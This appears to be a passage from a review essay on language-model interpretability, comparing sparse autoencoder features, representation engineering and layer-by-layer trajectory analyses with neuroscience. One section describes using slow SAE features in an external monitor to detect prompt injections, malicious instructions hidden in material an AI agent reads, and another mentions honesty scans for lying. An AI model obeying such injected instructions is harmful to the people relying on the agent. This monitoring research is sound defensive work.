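A computation might need several directions, which together span a *subspace*. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) tested whether removing a subspace could disable one task and spare another. They trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks and looked closely at two that have no computation in common. In one, the network must respond in the direction opposite a stimulus, and in the other, it must report which of two stimuli is stronger.

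In the networks with softplus units, whose output is always positive, 74% of the units specialised in one of the two tasks. In those with tanh units, whose output can also be negative, most units took part in both tasks. The researchers divided each network's activity into a part for each task and a remainder, then set each task's part to zero in turn. Their score is high when removing each part damages only its own task.

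| What the researchers removed | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Single units, chosen by selectivity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, removing units couldn't separate the tasks at all, but removing subspaces could partly separate them. This is good evidence that studying single units can miss separate computations.

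The evidence from language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues learned one subspace for syntax and one for meaning, and checked which sentences were close together in each. They scored how much better the syntax subspace was than the meaning subspace at finding a sentence with the same grammar, where 0 means no better and 1 means only the syntax subspace could do it. In one small model, the score was 0.33 when they divided the activity by units and 0.94 when they used subspaces at any angle. But they did not remove either subspace and measure the effect on the model's behaviour, so the result shows that the two kinds of information are separable without showing that the computations are separable too.

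### What representation engineering reads

Zou and colleagues classed representation engineering as Hopfieldian. Its basic method is to take pairs of prompts that differ mainly in one concept, subtract one prompt's activations from the other's, and compute the first principal component of the differences, called the *reading vector*. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough to find it. The dot product of the reading vector with a new activation estimates how strongly the concept is present.

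The reading vector is the same direction for every input, which Zou and colleagues acknowledge may make it less effective for controlling a model. They also propose a *contrast vector*, the difference between the activations for one input under two opposing prompts, such as an honest and a dishonest one. This vector varies with the input, but it compares two states at the same stage of processing, so it doesn't describe how either state leads to the next.

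Their scans for lying come closest to showing movement through state space. Each scan plots the honesty reading at every layer and token of an answer. Like a plot of a neuron's firing rate, it shows when the reading rises and falls, but it includes no rule that predicts the changes. *Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View* (2024) describes step-by-step reasoning as movement between representation spaces, but in practice each space is a single principal component for one layer. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, still treats finding such a direction as the foundational technique.

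Representation engineering therefore has more in common with Georgopoulos's population vector than with the dynamical half of the Hopfieldian view. Both use a weighted sum of the population's activity to estimate a variable that the researcher chose in advance. This can work well. In 2023, Zou and colleagues tested Llama 2 chat models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The models averaged 32% accuracy with the standard scoring method, but reading a direction for truthfulness identified the right answer 57–61% of the time.

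### Features that split as the dictionary grows

When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones. Even two SAEs of the same size learn partly different features if they start from different random weights. This is a problem for the feature view, because the variables a model uses shouldn't depend on the settings of the analysis.

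Peng and colleagues reply that the linear representation hypothesis predicts some of this variation. If a model has a fixed set of features, a small dictionary should contain the most common ones, and larger dictionaries should keep those and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues compare this to choosing a small vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every morning could invent one word for the pair, but separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would be more useful in the long run because they make it easier to describe a tree anywhere else.

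They also prove a more precise version. Suppose that a dictionary describes every activation exactly, using at most K features at a time, and that its features occur in a rich enough variety of combinations. Then every exact dictionary must sometimes use at least K features at a time, and any exact dictionary smaller than the original must sometimes use at least 2K. The theorem shows that such a dictionary would be hard to replace, but not that real models have one.

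To test the theory, researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with between 512 and 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had a match in every larger SAE. Between 26% and 59% of features also matched across SAEs trained on different kinds of text, compared with at most 15% for principal components. Some broad features disappeared in medium-sized SAEs, as critics would expect, but returned in larger ones.

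These results are good evidence against the idea that features just keep splitting. But 30% of the features in the smaller dictionaries still have no consistent match, and the results may not carry over to models that write text. Stability also doesn't show that the model uses a feature, since the same regularities in the text could lead every SAE to the same direction.

### Curved features

Some variables, such as the day of the week, don't fit along a single direction, because Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends even though they are neighbours. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that several language models arrange the days in a circle, which takes two dimensions. They define a feature as truly multi-dimensional if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active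 together. Latitude and longitude might count as two separate features, but the two coordinates of a circle can't, because each limits the possible values of the other.

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use the circle. On questions such as what day is two days from Monday, Mistral got 31 of 49 right and Llama got 29. The researchers replaced a day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average across all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has a circle of days but got only 8 questions right, about as many as it would by guessing, so having the circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

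The simplest fix is to let each feature have a few dimensions. An activation is still a sum of features, but some of them are positions on a curve or surface instead of strengths along a line. Engels and colleagues make this change. They also suggest that the circle may represent time continuously, because phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the circle of weekdays is a continuous path and found seven separate states. When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Times of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" had similar effects. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02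 hours. Prompts that left the choice between two days uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", mostly moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than around it. It was therefore premature to call the circle a continuous path, although the days do lie in order and the models use their positions. Weekdays are also discrete, so a variable such as colour might behave differently.

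Bhalla and colleagues found curves for years, temperatures and colours as well. An SAE can represent a curve with a few directions that span the space around it, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. Their SAEs used an inefficient mixture of the two. This gives another explanation for splitting, since a larger dictionary can cover the same curve in shorter pieces. Steering with one SAE feature often fails, perhaps because it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

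### Would a complete list of features explain a model?

The weak version of the feature view, that models represent some variables as directions, has plenty of support. The *strong feature hypothesis* adds that everything a model computes with is a direction, and that each direction has a meaning people can understand. If so, a complete list of a model's features would fully describe the model.

One problem is that finding a feature for Arabic text shows that a model recognises Arabic, but not how. Another is that some knowledge may have no feature at all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess program that, according to a rival programmer, thinks it should get its queen out early. The description was useful, but the program contained no such rule, and the habit came from many other rules working together. A model could also have variables that don't clearly correspond to anything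 in its text, such as a count of how often it has repeated some internal step.

Peng and colleagues' theory avoids the last problem because its features don't have to be understandable, but it doesn't help with knowledge that has no direction of its own. The strong hypothesis is probably false, but SAEs can still be useful.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team raised doubts about that usefulness in March 2025. It tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts missing from the training examples. Classifiers that used SAE features did worse than a linear probe, which learns a single direction in the raw activations from labelled examples. The team then made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Because the probe is itself a direction, this result counts against the dictionaries that SAEs learn, not against linear representation. SAEs also need no labels,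 which makes them more useful when researchers don't know what to look for. Bhalla and colleagues, for instance, found an unexpected curve for uncertainty in scientific writing by grouping SAE features that tend to be active or inactive together.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that the usefulness of SAEs was still under debate in late 2026. The November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists dead features, duplicate features, feature splitting and differences between training runs among their known faults. For now, SAEs are better at suggesting variables than at establishing that a model uses them, which requires steering or removal.

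### Features compared with tuned neurons

SAE features can look like tuned neurons. Bhalla and colleagues plotted feature activity against the year mentioned in a text and found smooth, overlapping curves, each covering only some of the years. Some features responded to the year's last digit, so their activity repeated every ten years, and others carried information about the decade. The features identified the year jointly, though no single feature did, much as broadly tuned cells jointly indicate the direction of a reach. The two fields also share a method, since SAEs developed from sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field used in 1996 to explain the responses of cells in visual cortex.

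The word "direction" makes the resemblance seem closer than it is. A motor cortical cell's preferred direction is a direction of hand movement, whereas a feature's direction lies in the model's state space. The nearest equivalent of a feature in the brain is a pattern of firing across many cells. A neuron also exists however anyone analyses it, while an SAE feature depends on the dictionary size, the sparsity setting and the training run, and may describe the activations without being part of the model's mechanism. SAE features are also sparse. A cell with cosine tuning changes its rate for almost every reach, but an SAE keeps nearly all its features silent on any given input because its designers built it to.

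An SAE also treats each token's activation as an independent example, so shuffling the saved activations would not change what it can learn. Its training therefore cannot show whether a direction keeps its meaning from one moment to the next. In motor cortex, what a cell's activity means often changes between planning a reach and making it.

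## The case for trajectories across a model's layers

The trajectory view focuses on how one layer's state leads to the next, which sparse autoencoders do not model. On this view, a *forward pass* (one run of a model over a text) moves each token's state along a path through state space, and the shape of that path helps explain what the model computes.

The view draws on the way each layer updates the residual stream:

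h_(l+1) = h_l + f_l(h_l)

Here h_l is a token's state before layer l, and f_l is what the layer computes and adds. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) points out that this update has the form of a step in Euler's method, a simple way to solve a differential equation numerically. To solve dh/dt = f(h), the computer calculates the rate of change at the present state, moves a short distance in that direction, and repeats. If layers are steps of this kind, researchers can describe the forward pass as motion, using terms such as velocity, curvature and attractors. In 2023 Borjan Geshkovski and colleagues extended the idea to attention by modelling tokens as interacting particles that gather into clusters as they pass through the layers.

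An update can have the form of an Euler step without approximating smooth motion. Take dx/dt = −x, starting from x = 1. After one unit of time, the exact solution is 0.368. Ten Euler steps of length 0.1 give 0.349, which is close, but a single step of length 1 gives 1 − 1 = 0. A transformer's layers approximate continuous motion only if each update is small and neighbouring layers compute similar functions, and the form of the update guarantees neither condition.

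### Recording a language model like a brain

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) borrowed their approach directly from research on neural populations. They recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at 64 points, two in each of its 32 layers, while it read 1,000 short passages. They analysed only the last token of each passage, and treated each entry of the stream as a "unit", like a single recorded neuron.

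Most units changed gradually. The correlation between a unit's values at successive points was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and it rose with depth. The steps between successive states also grew longer, growing fastest in the last third of the model, yet the states pointed in increasingly similar directions. Both can happen because the state itself gets longer. A sideways step of 2 turns a state of length 10 by about 11 degrees, while a sideways step of 10 turns a state of length 100 by only about 6 degrees.

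Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each unit's value against its rate of change from layer to layer. The average unit made 10.7 loops, compared with roughly none when they shuffled the layers. They likened the loops to *unstable periodic orbits*, closed paths that a system would repeat forever if undisturbed but leaves after a small push. A simpler explanation is that any value that rises and falls gradually will loop in this kind of plot, as a monkey's joint angles and velocities did. If a value goes 0, 1, 0, −1, its rate of change goes from positive to zero to negative and back to zero, which traces a loop. Shuffling the layers destroys the gradual change, so the shuffled control mainly shows that neighbouring layers resemble each other.

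Their perturbation experiment is more informative. They laid a grid of points over the plane of the first two principal components of the recorded states, and "teleported" the model's state to each point before running the remaining layers. After displacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the state tended to move back towards its normal path. After displacements at layer 0 it often ended up far away, and after displacements at layer 31 it recovered even less, though the model has hardly any layers left by then.

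The residual stream would not produce this recovery by itself. Each layer adds to what is already there, so a displacement persists unless later layers write something that cancels it. But the experiment used a single prompt, and each teleported state kept only two coordinates, with everything else set to the average. No text would put the model in such a state. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they stimulate a brain area with an electrode. The paper is also inconsistent about where the recovery happens. Its abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, but its results describe the most reliable recovery in the middle layers.

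### Do harder prompts bend the path?

If the path reflects the computation, different tasks should produce differently shaped paths. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) tested this with 150 short prompts and three small models. It measured curvature as the average angle between consecutive steps, so a straight path has zero curvature.

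| Prompts | GPT-2 Small | TinyLlama 1.1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning | 0.78 radians (45°) | 0.83 (48°) | 0.71 (41°) |
| Small changes of wording | 0.31 radians (18°) | 0.29 (17°) | 0.27 (15°) |

Analogies fell in between, at 0.54 to 0.61 radians. In untrained models with the same architecture, the differences between types of prompt were below 0.05 radians, so they seem to depend on what the models learned.

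It is much less clear that they depend on reasoning. Each type had only 30 prompts, and the types differed in wording as well as difficulty. Pandey and colleagues used the state of one token for single-word concepts such as "cat", but they averaged over all the tokens for longer prompts, and averaging could change the shape of the path. They also acknowledge that they made no interventions, so the extra bending might play no role in producing the answers.

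They also report that the states for the ambiguous word "bank" in a sentence about rivers and in one about savings began close together and moved apart, until in GPT-2 they were 5.6 times as far apart as at the start. However, the figure's caption gives a ratio of 6.5 and labels it "mock data", so someone should repeat the measurements before anyone relies on them.

*Curved Inference* (Manson, 2025) controlled the wording more tightly. Each set of prompts began with a neutral sentence, such as an instruction to practise a talk "repeatedly", and the variants replaced one word with a more charged one, such as "nervously" or "desperately". Manson measured lengths and angles after multiplying each step by the matrix that converts the model's final state into scores for the next token, so a step counted as long only if it would change those scores substantially. Stronger wording bent the path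 more in Llama 3.2 3B, but the difference between moderate and strong wording was less clear in Gemma 3 1B. Neutral sentences also bent the path, so bending alone doesn't indicate emotional or moral content.

*The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano, 2025) compares the effects of deleting "river" and deleting "yesterday" from sentences such as "They went to the river bank yesterday". In BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions at once, deleting "river" changed the path of "bank" more, and the two paths differed in their turns as well as their endpoints. The researchers liken this to the sun's mass bending starlight, but the result doesn't require a curved space. When "river" is present, attention can add different vectors to the state of "bank", and a path through flat space bends when its steps change direction.

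### Judging answers by their motion

Damirchi and colleagues tested whether the movement of a model's state across layers could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. They appended each possible answer to its question, ran the model on the combined text, and recorded every token's state at every layer. They first tried measures chosen in advance, including step size, acceleration, the angle between steps and total path length. Step size worked best, but no measure was reliable across question sets, and the results were even less consistent in Qwen2.5 14B than in Llama 3.1 8B.

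They then trained a small recurrent network to classify answers from the sequence of *displacements*, the differences between each layer's state and the next. They compared it with a linear probe on the middle layer, a classifier that used the same displacements but ignored their order, and the same recurrent network trained on the states instead. The table gives each classifier's average accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on question sets it was not trained on.

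| Training questions | Linear probe | Displacements, order ignored | States in order | Displacements in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5% | 73.2% | 83.6% | 79.3% |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0% | 72.8% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1% | 72.7% | 69.9% | 76.8% |

The classifier that used displacements in order beat the linear probe every time. It also beat the order-free classifier by about 4 to 6 points, so the order of the displacements carries useful information. A classifier trained on ARC-Easy also beat a fine-tuned copy of the model on four of five other question sets.

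The results give less support for favoring motion over position. Sequences of ordinary states did better than displacements after training on ARC-Challenge, slightly better after ARC-Easy, and much worse after OpenBookQA. Motion and position are also hard to separate, because adding up a token's displacements gives its current state minus its starting state. A recurrent network could learn to add them up, so giving it only displacements doesn't stop it from using position.

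Movement across layers also doesn't account for the whole advantage. When the classifiers used only the last token's path through the layers, the one trained on ARC-Challenge fell from 79.3% to 73.7% on the other question sets. The one trained on ARC-Easy hardly changed, going from 76.3% to 76.1%.

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) argues that motion alone leaves out essential information about where the state is. Its detector combines the displacement classifier with two limited descriptions of position. One assigns the answer's final token to one of 128 learned regions of state space. The other records the direction, but not the length, of the answer's states at six middle-to-late layers. The researchers limited this information because a full state also reveals the answer's wording, which a classifier could use as a shortcut.

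The scoring was demanding, counting an item as correct only if the right answer outscored every wrong one. After training on ARC-Challenge, the motion-only classifier averaged 63.2% on the other question sets, slightly below a linear probe at 64.1%, while a detector combining motion and position reached 75.2%. Motion alone beat the probe after training on each of the other five question sets. Adding position improved on motion alone by 7 to 12 points across the six training sets, and making the motion-only classifier four times as wide didn't close the gap.

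This finding counts against reading a computation from its motion alone, but it is compatible with the dynamical view. A dynamical rule takes the state as its input, so a description without the state is incomplete. In the earlier two-variable model of a monkey's decision, the state returns to the line attractor in the same way wherever it is along the line, and only its position along the line gives the choice. However, the two descriptions of position ignore the order of the layers, so much of the improvement comes from information that supporters of the feature view could equally cite.

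Both detectors evaluate answers that the researchers supplied. Neither study shows that the model itself uses the patterns the detector found. The same problem arose in motor cortex, where decoding a variable from neural activity did not show that the cortex computes with it.

### Smooth paths without learning

Much of the smoothness in these paths could come from the architecture. Suppose a layer adds a random update at right angles to the current state and a fifth as long. The cosine of the angle between the old state and the new one is

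1/√(1 + 0.2²) = 0.98

If 32 layers do this, the first and last states still have a cosine similarity of about 0.53. The state also grows by about 87%, and the steps grow by the same proportion because each update is a fixed fraction of the state. So even a path with no meaningful direction shows the continuity, growth and acceleration that Fernando and Guitchounts noticed first.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, worked out what to expect from accumulation alone. They scored the similarity of every pair of layers from 0 to 1, using the states produced by 10,000 passages, and combined the scores into one number:

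effective depth = L² / (sum of the similarities between all pairs of layers)

The sum counts each pair in both orders and includes each layer paired with itself. A model with L layers scores 1 if all its layers have the same states and L if they have nothing in common. If every layer adds an equally large update unrelated to all the others, the similarity between layers 10 and 20 under this measure is 10/20, because half of what is in the later state was already in the earlier one. With three layers, the similarities are 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3, so the effective depth is 9/(3 + 2 × 1.5) = 1.5. For L layers, it is 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. A 32-layer model would have an effective depth of only 1.94, even though each layer's update is unrelated to the others.

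Fifteen of the sixteen models they tested scored 20–44% below this reference value, largely because updates from different layers resembled one another. Untrained copies had similarly low scores. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has an effective depth of about 1.5 after training and about 1.1 with random weights. A low score therefore doesn't mean that most layers are idle. Nor is a smooth path necessarily a result of training, since Pandey and colleagues' untrained models also had smooth paths, with a cosine above 0.92 between neighbouring layers throughout. Effective depth also can't detect the work of a layer that only rotates the whole set of states, because the similarity score ignores such rotations.

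Plotting a trajectory in only a few dimensions can make it look more regular than it is. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved this for long random walks in spaces with far more dimensions than steps. After t of n steps, the walk's position on the kth principal component is proportional to cos(πkt/n), and that component holds 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component therefore holds about 61% and the second about 15%. Plotted on these two components, the walk traces a smooth U-shaped arc, even though it has no preferred direction at any step.

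The theorem doesn't directly explain Fernando and Guitchounts's plots, because it covers a single walk and they pooled paths from many texts. But it does mean that a low-dimensional curve is weak evidence for low-dimensional dynamics. Dyer and Kording (2023) give neuroscientists a similar warning about dimensionality reduction in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*. In motor cortex, PCA produced an arc from the activity of cells that merely fired in order.

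As a control, Di Sipio and colleagues generated 1,000 paths with the same step lengths but random directions for each word they studied in 12 BERT-like models. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle, so nearly all the turns in the random paths were between 80 and 100 degrees. The trained models made many turns outside that range, including 633 of 2,300 in the large version of BERT. This is good evidence that the updates have some structure. Across all 12 models, though, about 81% of the turns were between 80 and 100 degrees, the range expected from a random walk.

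These angles also differ greatly from the averages of 15 to 48 degrees that Pandey and colleagues reported. Even their most "curved" reasoning paths are much straighter than a random walk. The disagreement has several possible causes, since the two studies used different kinds of model, and one followed single words while the other mostly averaged over tokens. A random-direction control in the second study would have made it easier to interpret.

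| Control | Question it helps to answer | Studies that ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained copy of the model | Does the pattern depend on training? | Gahtan and colleagues; Pandey and colleagues |
| Same step lengths, random directions | Would unrelated updates produce it? | Di Sipio and colleagues; Gahtan and colleagues used a mathematical equivalent |
| Shuffled layers | Does the order of the states matter? | Fernando and Guitchounts; Pandey and colleagues |
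| Moving the state during a run | Do later layers correct the change? | Fernando and Guitchounts |

To test convincingly for attractors, researchers could displace the state by the same amount in a trained model and an untrained copy, using states that real texts produce, and compare how much of the displacement remains at each later layer. Recovery only in the trained model would be hard to attribute to the architecture.

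### A new rule at every layer

Even with perfect controls, the analogy with a brain area or a recurrent network is limited, because an ordinary transformer's rule changes from layer to layer. The system is therefore not autonomous, and fixed points lose their usual meaning. If layer 5 adds nothing to a state, layer 6 may still move it a long way.

A model with one variable and two alternating layers illustrates the problem. Layer A halves the state, so its fixed point is 0. Layer B halves the state and then adds 2, so its fixed point is 4. The table shows how two starting states change over six layers.

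| Start | After A | After B | After A | After B | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.63 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.75 |

Neither path settles at 0 or at 4. Someone who found each layer's fixed points, as Sussillo and Barak did for recurrent networks, would identify the points correctly but be misled about where the state goes. The usual fix is to include the layer number in the state. This makes the rule formally constant, but it doesn't restore the fixed points, because the layer number keeps increasing.

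The two paths do converge, however, from 8 apart to about 0.13 apart. Convergence is well defined even when the rule keeps changing, and it is probably the most useful meaning of "attractor-like" for an ordinary transformer. The teleportation experiment also tried to measure convergence. Pandey and colleagues use the term to mean that prompts on the same topic, such as animals, end up closer to one another than to other prompts in the later layers. That could happen because the prompts have similar content, even if the model doesn't correct disturbances.

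The differential equation can allow for a changing rule if it is written as dh/dt = f(h, t), where t is depth. But an equation for a single token is still incomplete, because attention brings in information from other tokens. Two tokens can therefore have identical states at one layer and different states at the next. Neuroscientists would call the other tokens an input. The complete state at any layer consists of the residual streams of all the tokens, but most of the layer studies follow one token or an average.

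### Models that repeat one block

Some language models do apply the same rule many times. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained one with 3.5 billion weights, in which a few initial layers encode the text, a block of four layers runs as many times as the user chooses, and a few final layers produce the prediction. The repeated block follows

s_(i+1) = R(s_i, e)

where s is the state, R is the whole block and e is the encoded text, which stays the same on every pass. The state starts from random numbers. With e held constant, the rule really is autonomous, as long as researchers compare states once per pass and not once per layer.

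The toy model shows why this matters. If layers A and B form one block, each pass changes x to x/4 + 2. This rule has a fixed point at 8/3, and each pass reduces the distance between x and that point to a quarter of what it was. At the fixed point, the state still moves within the block, from 8/3 to 4/3 and back, but it ends every pass where it started.

When Geiping and colleagues followed the state over many passes, they saw it settle towards a fixed point for many tokens. For some, including important numbers in an arithmetic problem, the state moved in an orbit, and for others it kept drifting in one direction. They plotted the paths using principal components, so the warning about random walks applies to the pictures. But here a researcher can check directly by continuing to run the block and measuring, in all the dimensions, whether the state returns to where it was a certain number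 of passes earlier.

Sussillo and Barak's search for fixed points also applies here, by finding states that minimize |R(s, e) − s|². Near such a state, small displacements die away if every eigenvalue of the block's matrix of slopes has an absolute value below 1. The search has to cover all the tokens in the text at once because the block includes attention between them.

Ouro, a family of looped models that researchers at ByteDance and elsewhere released later in 2025, is less suitable because it normally makes only four passes, too few to see where a state would settle. Fixed points in a recurrent-depth model also can't show that ordinary transformers have something similar. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of passes at random during training, so their model had to produce good predictions whether it stopped early or late. A state that settles is a natural way to do that. An ordinary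 transformer always runs each layer exactly once, so this reason for a state to settle doesn't apply to it.

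## The case for trajectories across a text

One argument for treating the sequence of tokens as the time that matters in a language model is that a transformer's rule changes from layer to layer but stays the same from token to token. Language itself provides another argument, because a subject can last for pages, a scene for a paragraph and a grammatical ambiguity for a few words, and a model needs information about all three to predict what comes next. To find out how the model carries that information, researchers pick one layer and follow its activations along the text.

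### Activations that build on earlier ones

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured these activations in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, and in Llama 3.1 8B. They first estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy at each position in a text. They collected activations from the same position in many texts, scaled each one to length 1, and calculated

dimension = 1 / (average squared cosine between activations from two different texts)

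The estimated number of dimensions is k if the activations are spread evenly over k directions at right angles. This estimate rose steadily along the text, but it stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the order of the activations within each text.

They also tested how much of a token's activation a weighted sum of earlier activations could reconstruct. The activations of the previous 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance, while 500 random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would capture only about 12%.

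### The assumption inside a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) ignores all of this, because it encodes each token separately. Lubana and colleagues show that its training objective also contains an assumption about time. Over a text of T tokens, the loss adds up each token's reconstruction error and its sparsity penalty, λ‖z_t‖₁, where z_t lists the feature strengths at token t and ‖z_t‖₁ is their sum. Making the loss small is the same as making exp(−loss) large, which has the form of Bayes' rule. The errors give the probability of the activations if the features are known. The penalties give the *prior*, the probability of the features before anyone has seen the activations:

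P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λ‖z₁‖₁) × exp(−λ‖z₂‖₁) × … × exp(−λ‖z_T‖₁)

The prior has one factor per token, so it treats the tokens as independent. The factors are identical, so the expected number of active features is about the same at the end of a text as at the beginning. With λ at 0.2, a "Harry Potter" feature that stays at strength 2 for ten tokens adds 4 to the loss. Ten unrelated features that each appear once at strength 2 also add 4, although the first pattern is much more likely in real text.

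This prior doesn't force the features to be independent. Each activation already contains context, so the same feature can still appear at ten tokens in a row. The more serious problem arises when an SAE can use only K features per token. If the activations near some point lie on a surface where they can vary in m independent directions, and K is smaller than m, any fixed set of K features can reproduce only K dimensions of that variation. The SAE then has to switch features within the neighbourhood to keep its error low. On a two-dimensional surface with one feature allowed at a time, each feature covers a thin strip. Two almost identical activations can therefore have no features in common, which may be another cause of feature splitting.

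Lubana and colleagues prove this, but their measurements don't establish that m exceeds K in real models. They counted the directions that activations from many texts occupy, and even a one-dimensional curve can span hundreds of dimensions.

### Separating the predictable from the new

Their alternative, *Temporal Feature Analysis*, splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens can account for and a part that they can't:

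1. Encode every token's activation x with the dictionary D, using ReLU(Dᵀx).
2. Use an attention layer to compare the current token with all the earlier ones and form a weighted mixture of their codes. This is the *predictable code*, z_p.
3. Subtract Dz_p from the activation and give the remainder to an ordinary SAE, which keeps only its largest entries. This is the *novel code*, z_n.
4. Rebuild the activation as D(z_p + z_n) and train all the parts together to reduce the error. Only the novel code has to be sparse.

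"Predictable" is a slightly misleading name, because the current activation helps choose the mixture in step 2. The method still assumes independence over time, but only for the novel code.

It rebuilt activations about as accurately as ordinary SAEs. The predictable code supplied 74–81% of the reconstruction, measured by vector length, but explained only 11–17% of the variance by itself, while the novel code explained 64–66%. So the novel code, which works like an ordinary SAE, still captured most of what distinguishes one activation from another.

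To test for event boundaries, the researchers had GPT-5 write 50 short stories with abrupt changes of scene and label the events. Predictable codes were much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events. Novel codes and ordinary SAE codes showed little similarity even within an event.

They also used garden-path sentences, which at first lead the reader to a wrong analysis. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb. When the researchers clustered the tokens by their SAE codes, the clusters followed the misleading reading, whereas clusters of predictable codes followed the correct one. They then compared 50 such sentences with clear versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarities between the codes for subject, verb and object were nearly the same in both versions for the predictable codes, but differed greatly for the SAE codes.

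Both results come partly from the method's design. A mixture of earlier codes tends to change slowly whatever the model is doing, so a fairer comparison would be with SAE codes averaged over the preceding tokens. In the garden-path sentence, the model computes its activation at "man" before it reaches "the boat", so that activation can't contain the resolved reading. The predictable code for "the boat" is partly made from the code for "man", so the two would be similar anyway.

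An intervention gives better evidence. The researchers placed nine words on a three-by-three grid and gave the model a 500-token random walk between neighbouring words. The model began to predict neighbours correctly, and the predictable codes reproduced the layout of the grid. Replacing the final token's code with another word's code moved the predictions to that word's neighbours for four of the nine words. Doing the same with SAE codes had almost no effect. This is a modest success, but the averaging in step 2 can't explain the change in predictions.

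### A timescale for each feature

In Temporal Feature Analysis, the researcher decides in advance which part of the code carries context. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) instead have the model learn how long each feature should last, in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*. They first checked that ordinary SAE features persist. After a feature became active, later activations stayed aligned with its direction, and did so for longer in real documents than in sequences of sentences taken from different documents. The duration varied widely between features.

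Their SAE gives each feature j a running state h_j, which it updates from the feature's activity a_j at every token:

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

Here λ_j is a number between 0 and 1 that the SAE learns, distinct from the λ in the sparsity penalty. The decoder rebuilds the model's activation from the states. Suppose a feature is active once, at strength 10. If λ_j is 0.5, the feature's state rises to 5, then falls below 0.01 ten tokens later. If λ_j is 0.95, the state rises only to 0.5 but is still 0.3 ten tokens later.

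Most of the 16,384 features were fast. In Gemma 2 2B, the new SAE explained 73% of the variance, the same as the best ordinary one. Automated descriptions predicted the activity of fast features better than that of slow ones, with scores of 0.89 and 0.79. But the slow features tracked the subject better. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects into one sequence and trained a probe to identify the current subject. The probe worked nearly as well with the slowest features as with features chosen using the subject labels.

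They also tried the method on prompt injections, malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Gemma 2 2B served as an external monitor, reading records of an agent's work. A probe trained at the end of the suspicious passage was most accurate at that point when it used fast features or an ordinary SAE, but its accuracy fell towards chance later in the text. With slow features, the probe kept more of the signal up to 350 tokens later.

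Part of that memory may belong to the SAE rather than the language model. The state h_j carries old activity forward by design, so a probe could detect an injection that the model's own activations no longer reflect. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that both the stored state and renewed activity may contribute. Steering the monitor along the slow features' directions changed its answer about whether an injection had occurred more than steering along other features did, but this doesn't show how long the model itself retains the signal.

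The update rule is a very limited account of dynamics. Each feature's state depends only on that feature's own past, so without new activity it can only decay. The rule cannot describe even the cycle in which neurons A and B drive each other.

### Belief states

A *belief state* assigns a probability to each possible condition of something hidden. Its content, the set of probabilities, is harder to separate from its motion, since Bayes' rule determines how the probabilities change with each new token.

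Suppose that a hidden source is in state 1 or state 2 and stays where it is with probability 0.9 at each step. It emits the symbol A with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2, and otherwise emits B. An observer starts with a probability of 0.5 for state 1 and sees A, then B:

after A: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

one step later: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

after B: (0.74 × 0.2) / (0.74 × 0.2 + 0.26 × 0.8) = 0.42

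If B comes first and then A, the result is 0.58, so the order matters as well as the number of each symbol. If the source keeps emitting A, the belief climbs to a fixed point at about 0.96 and stays there.

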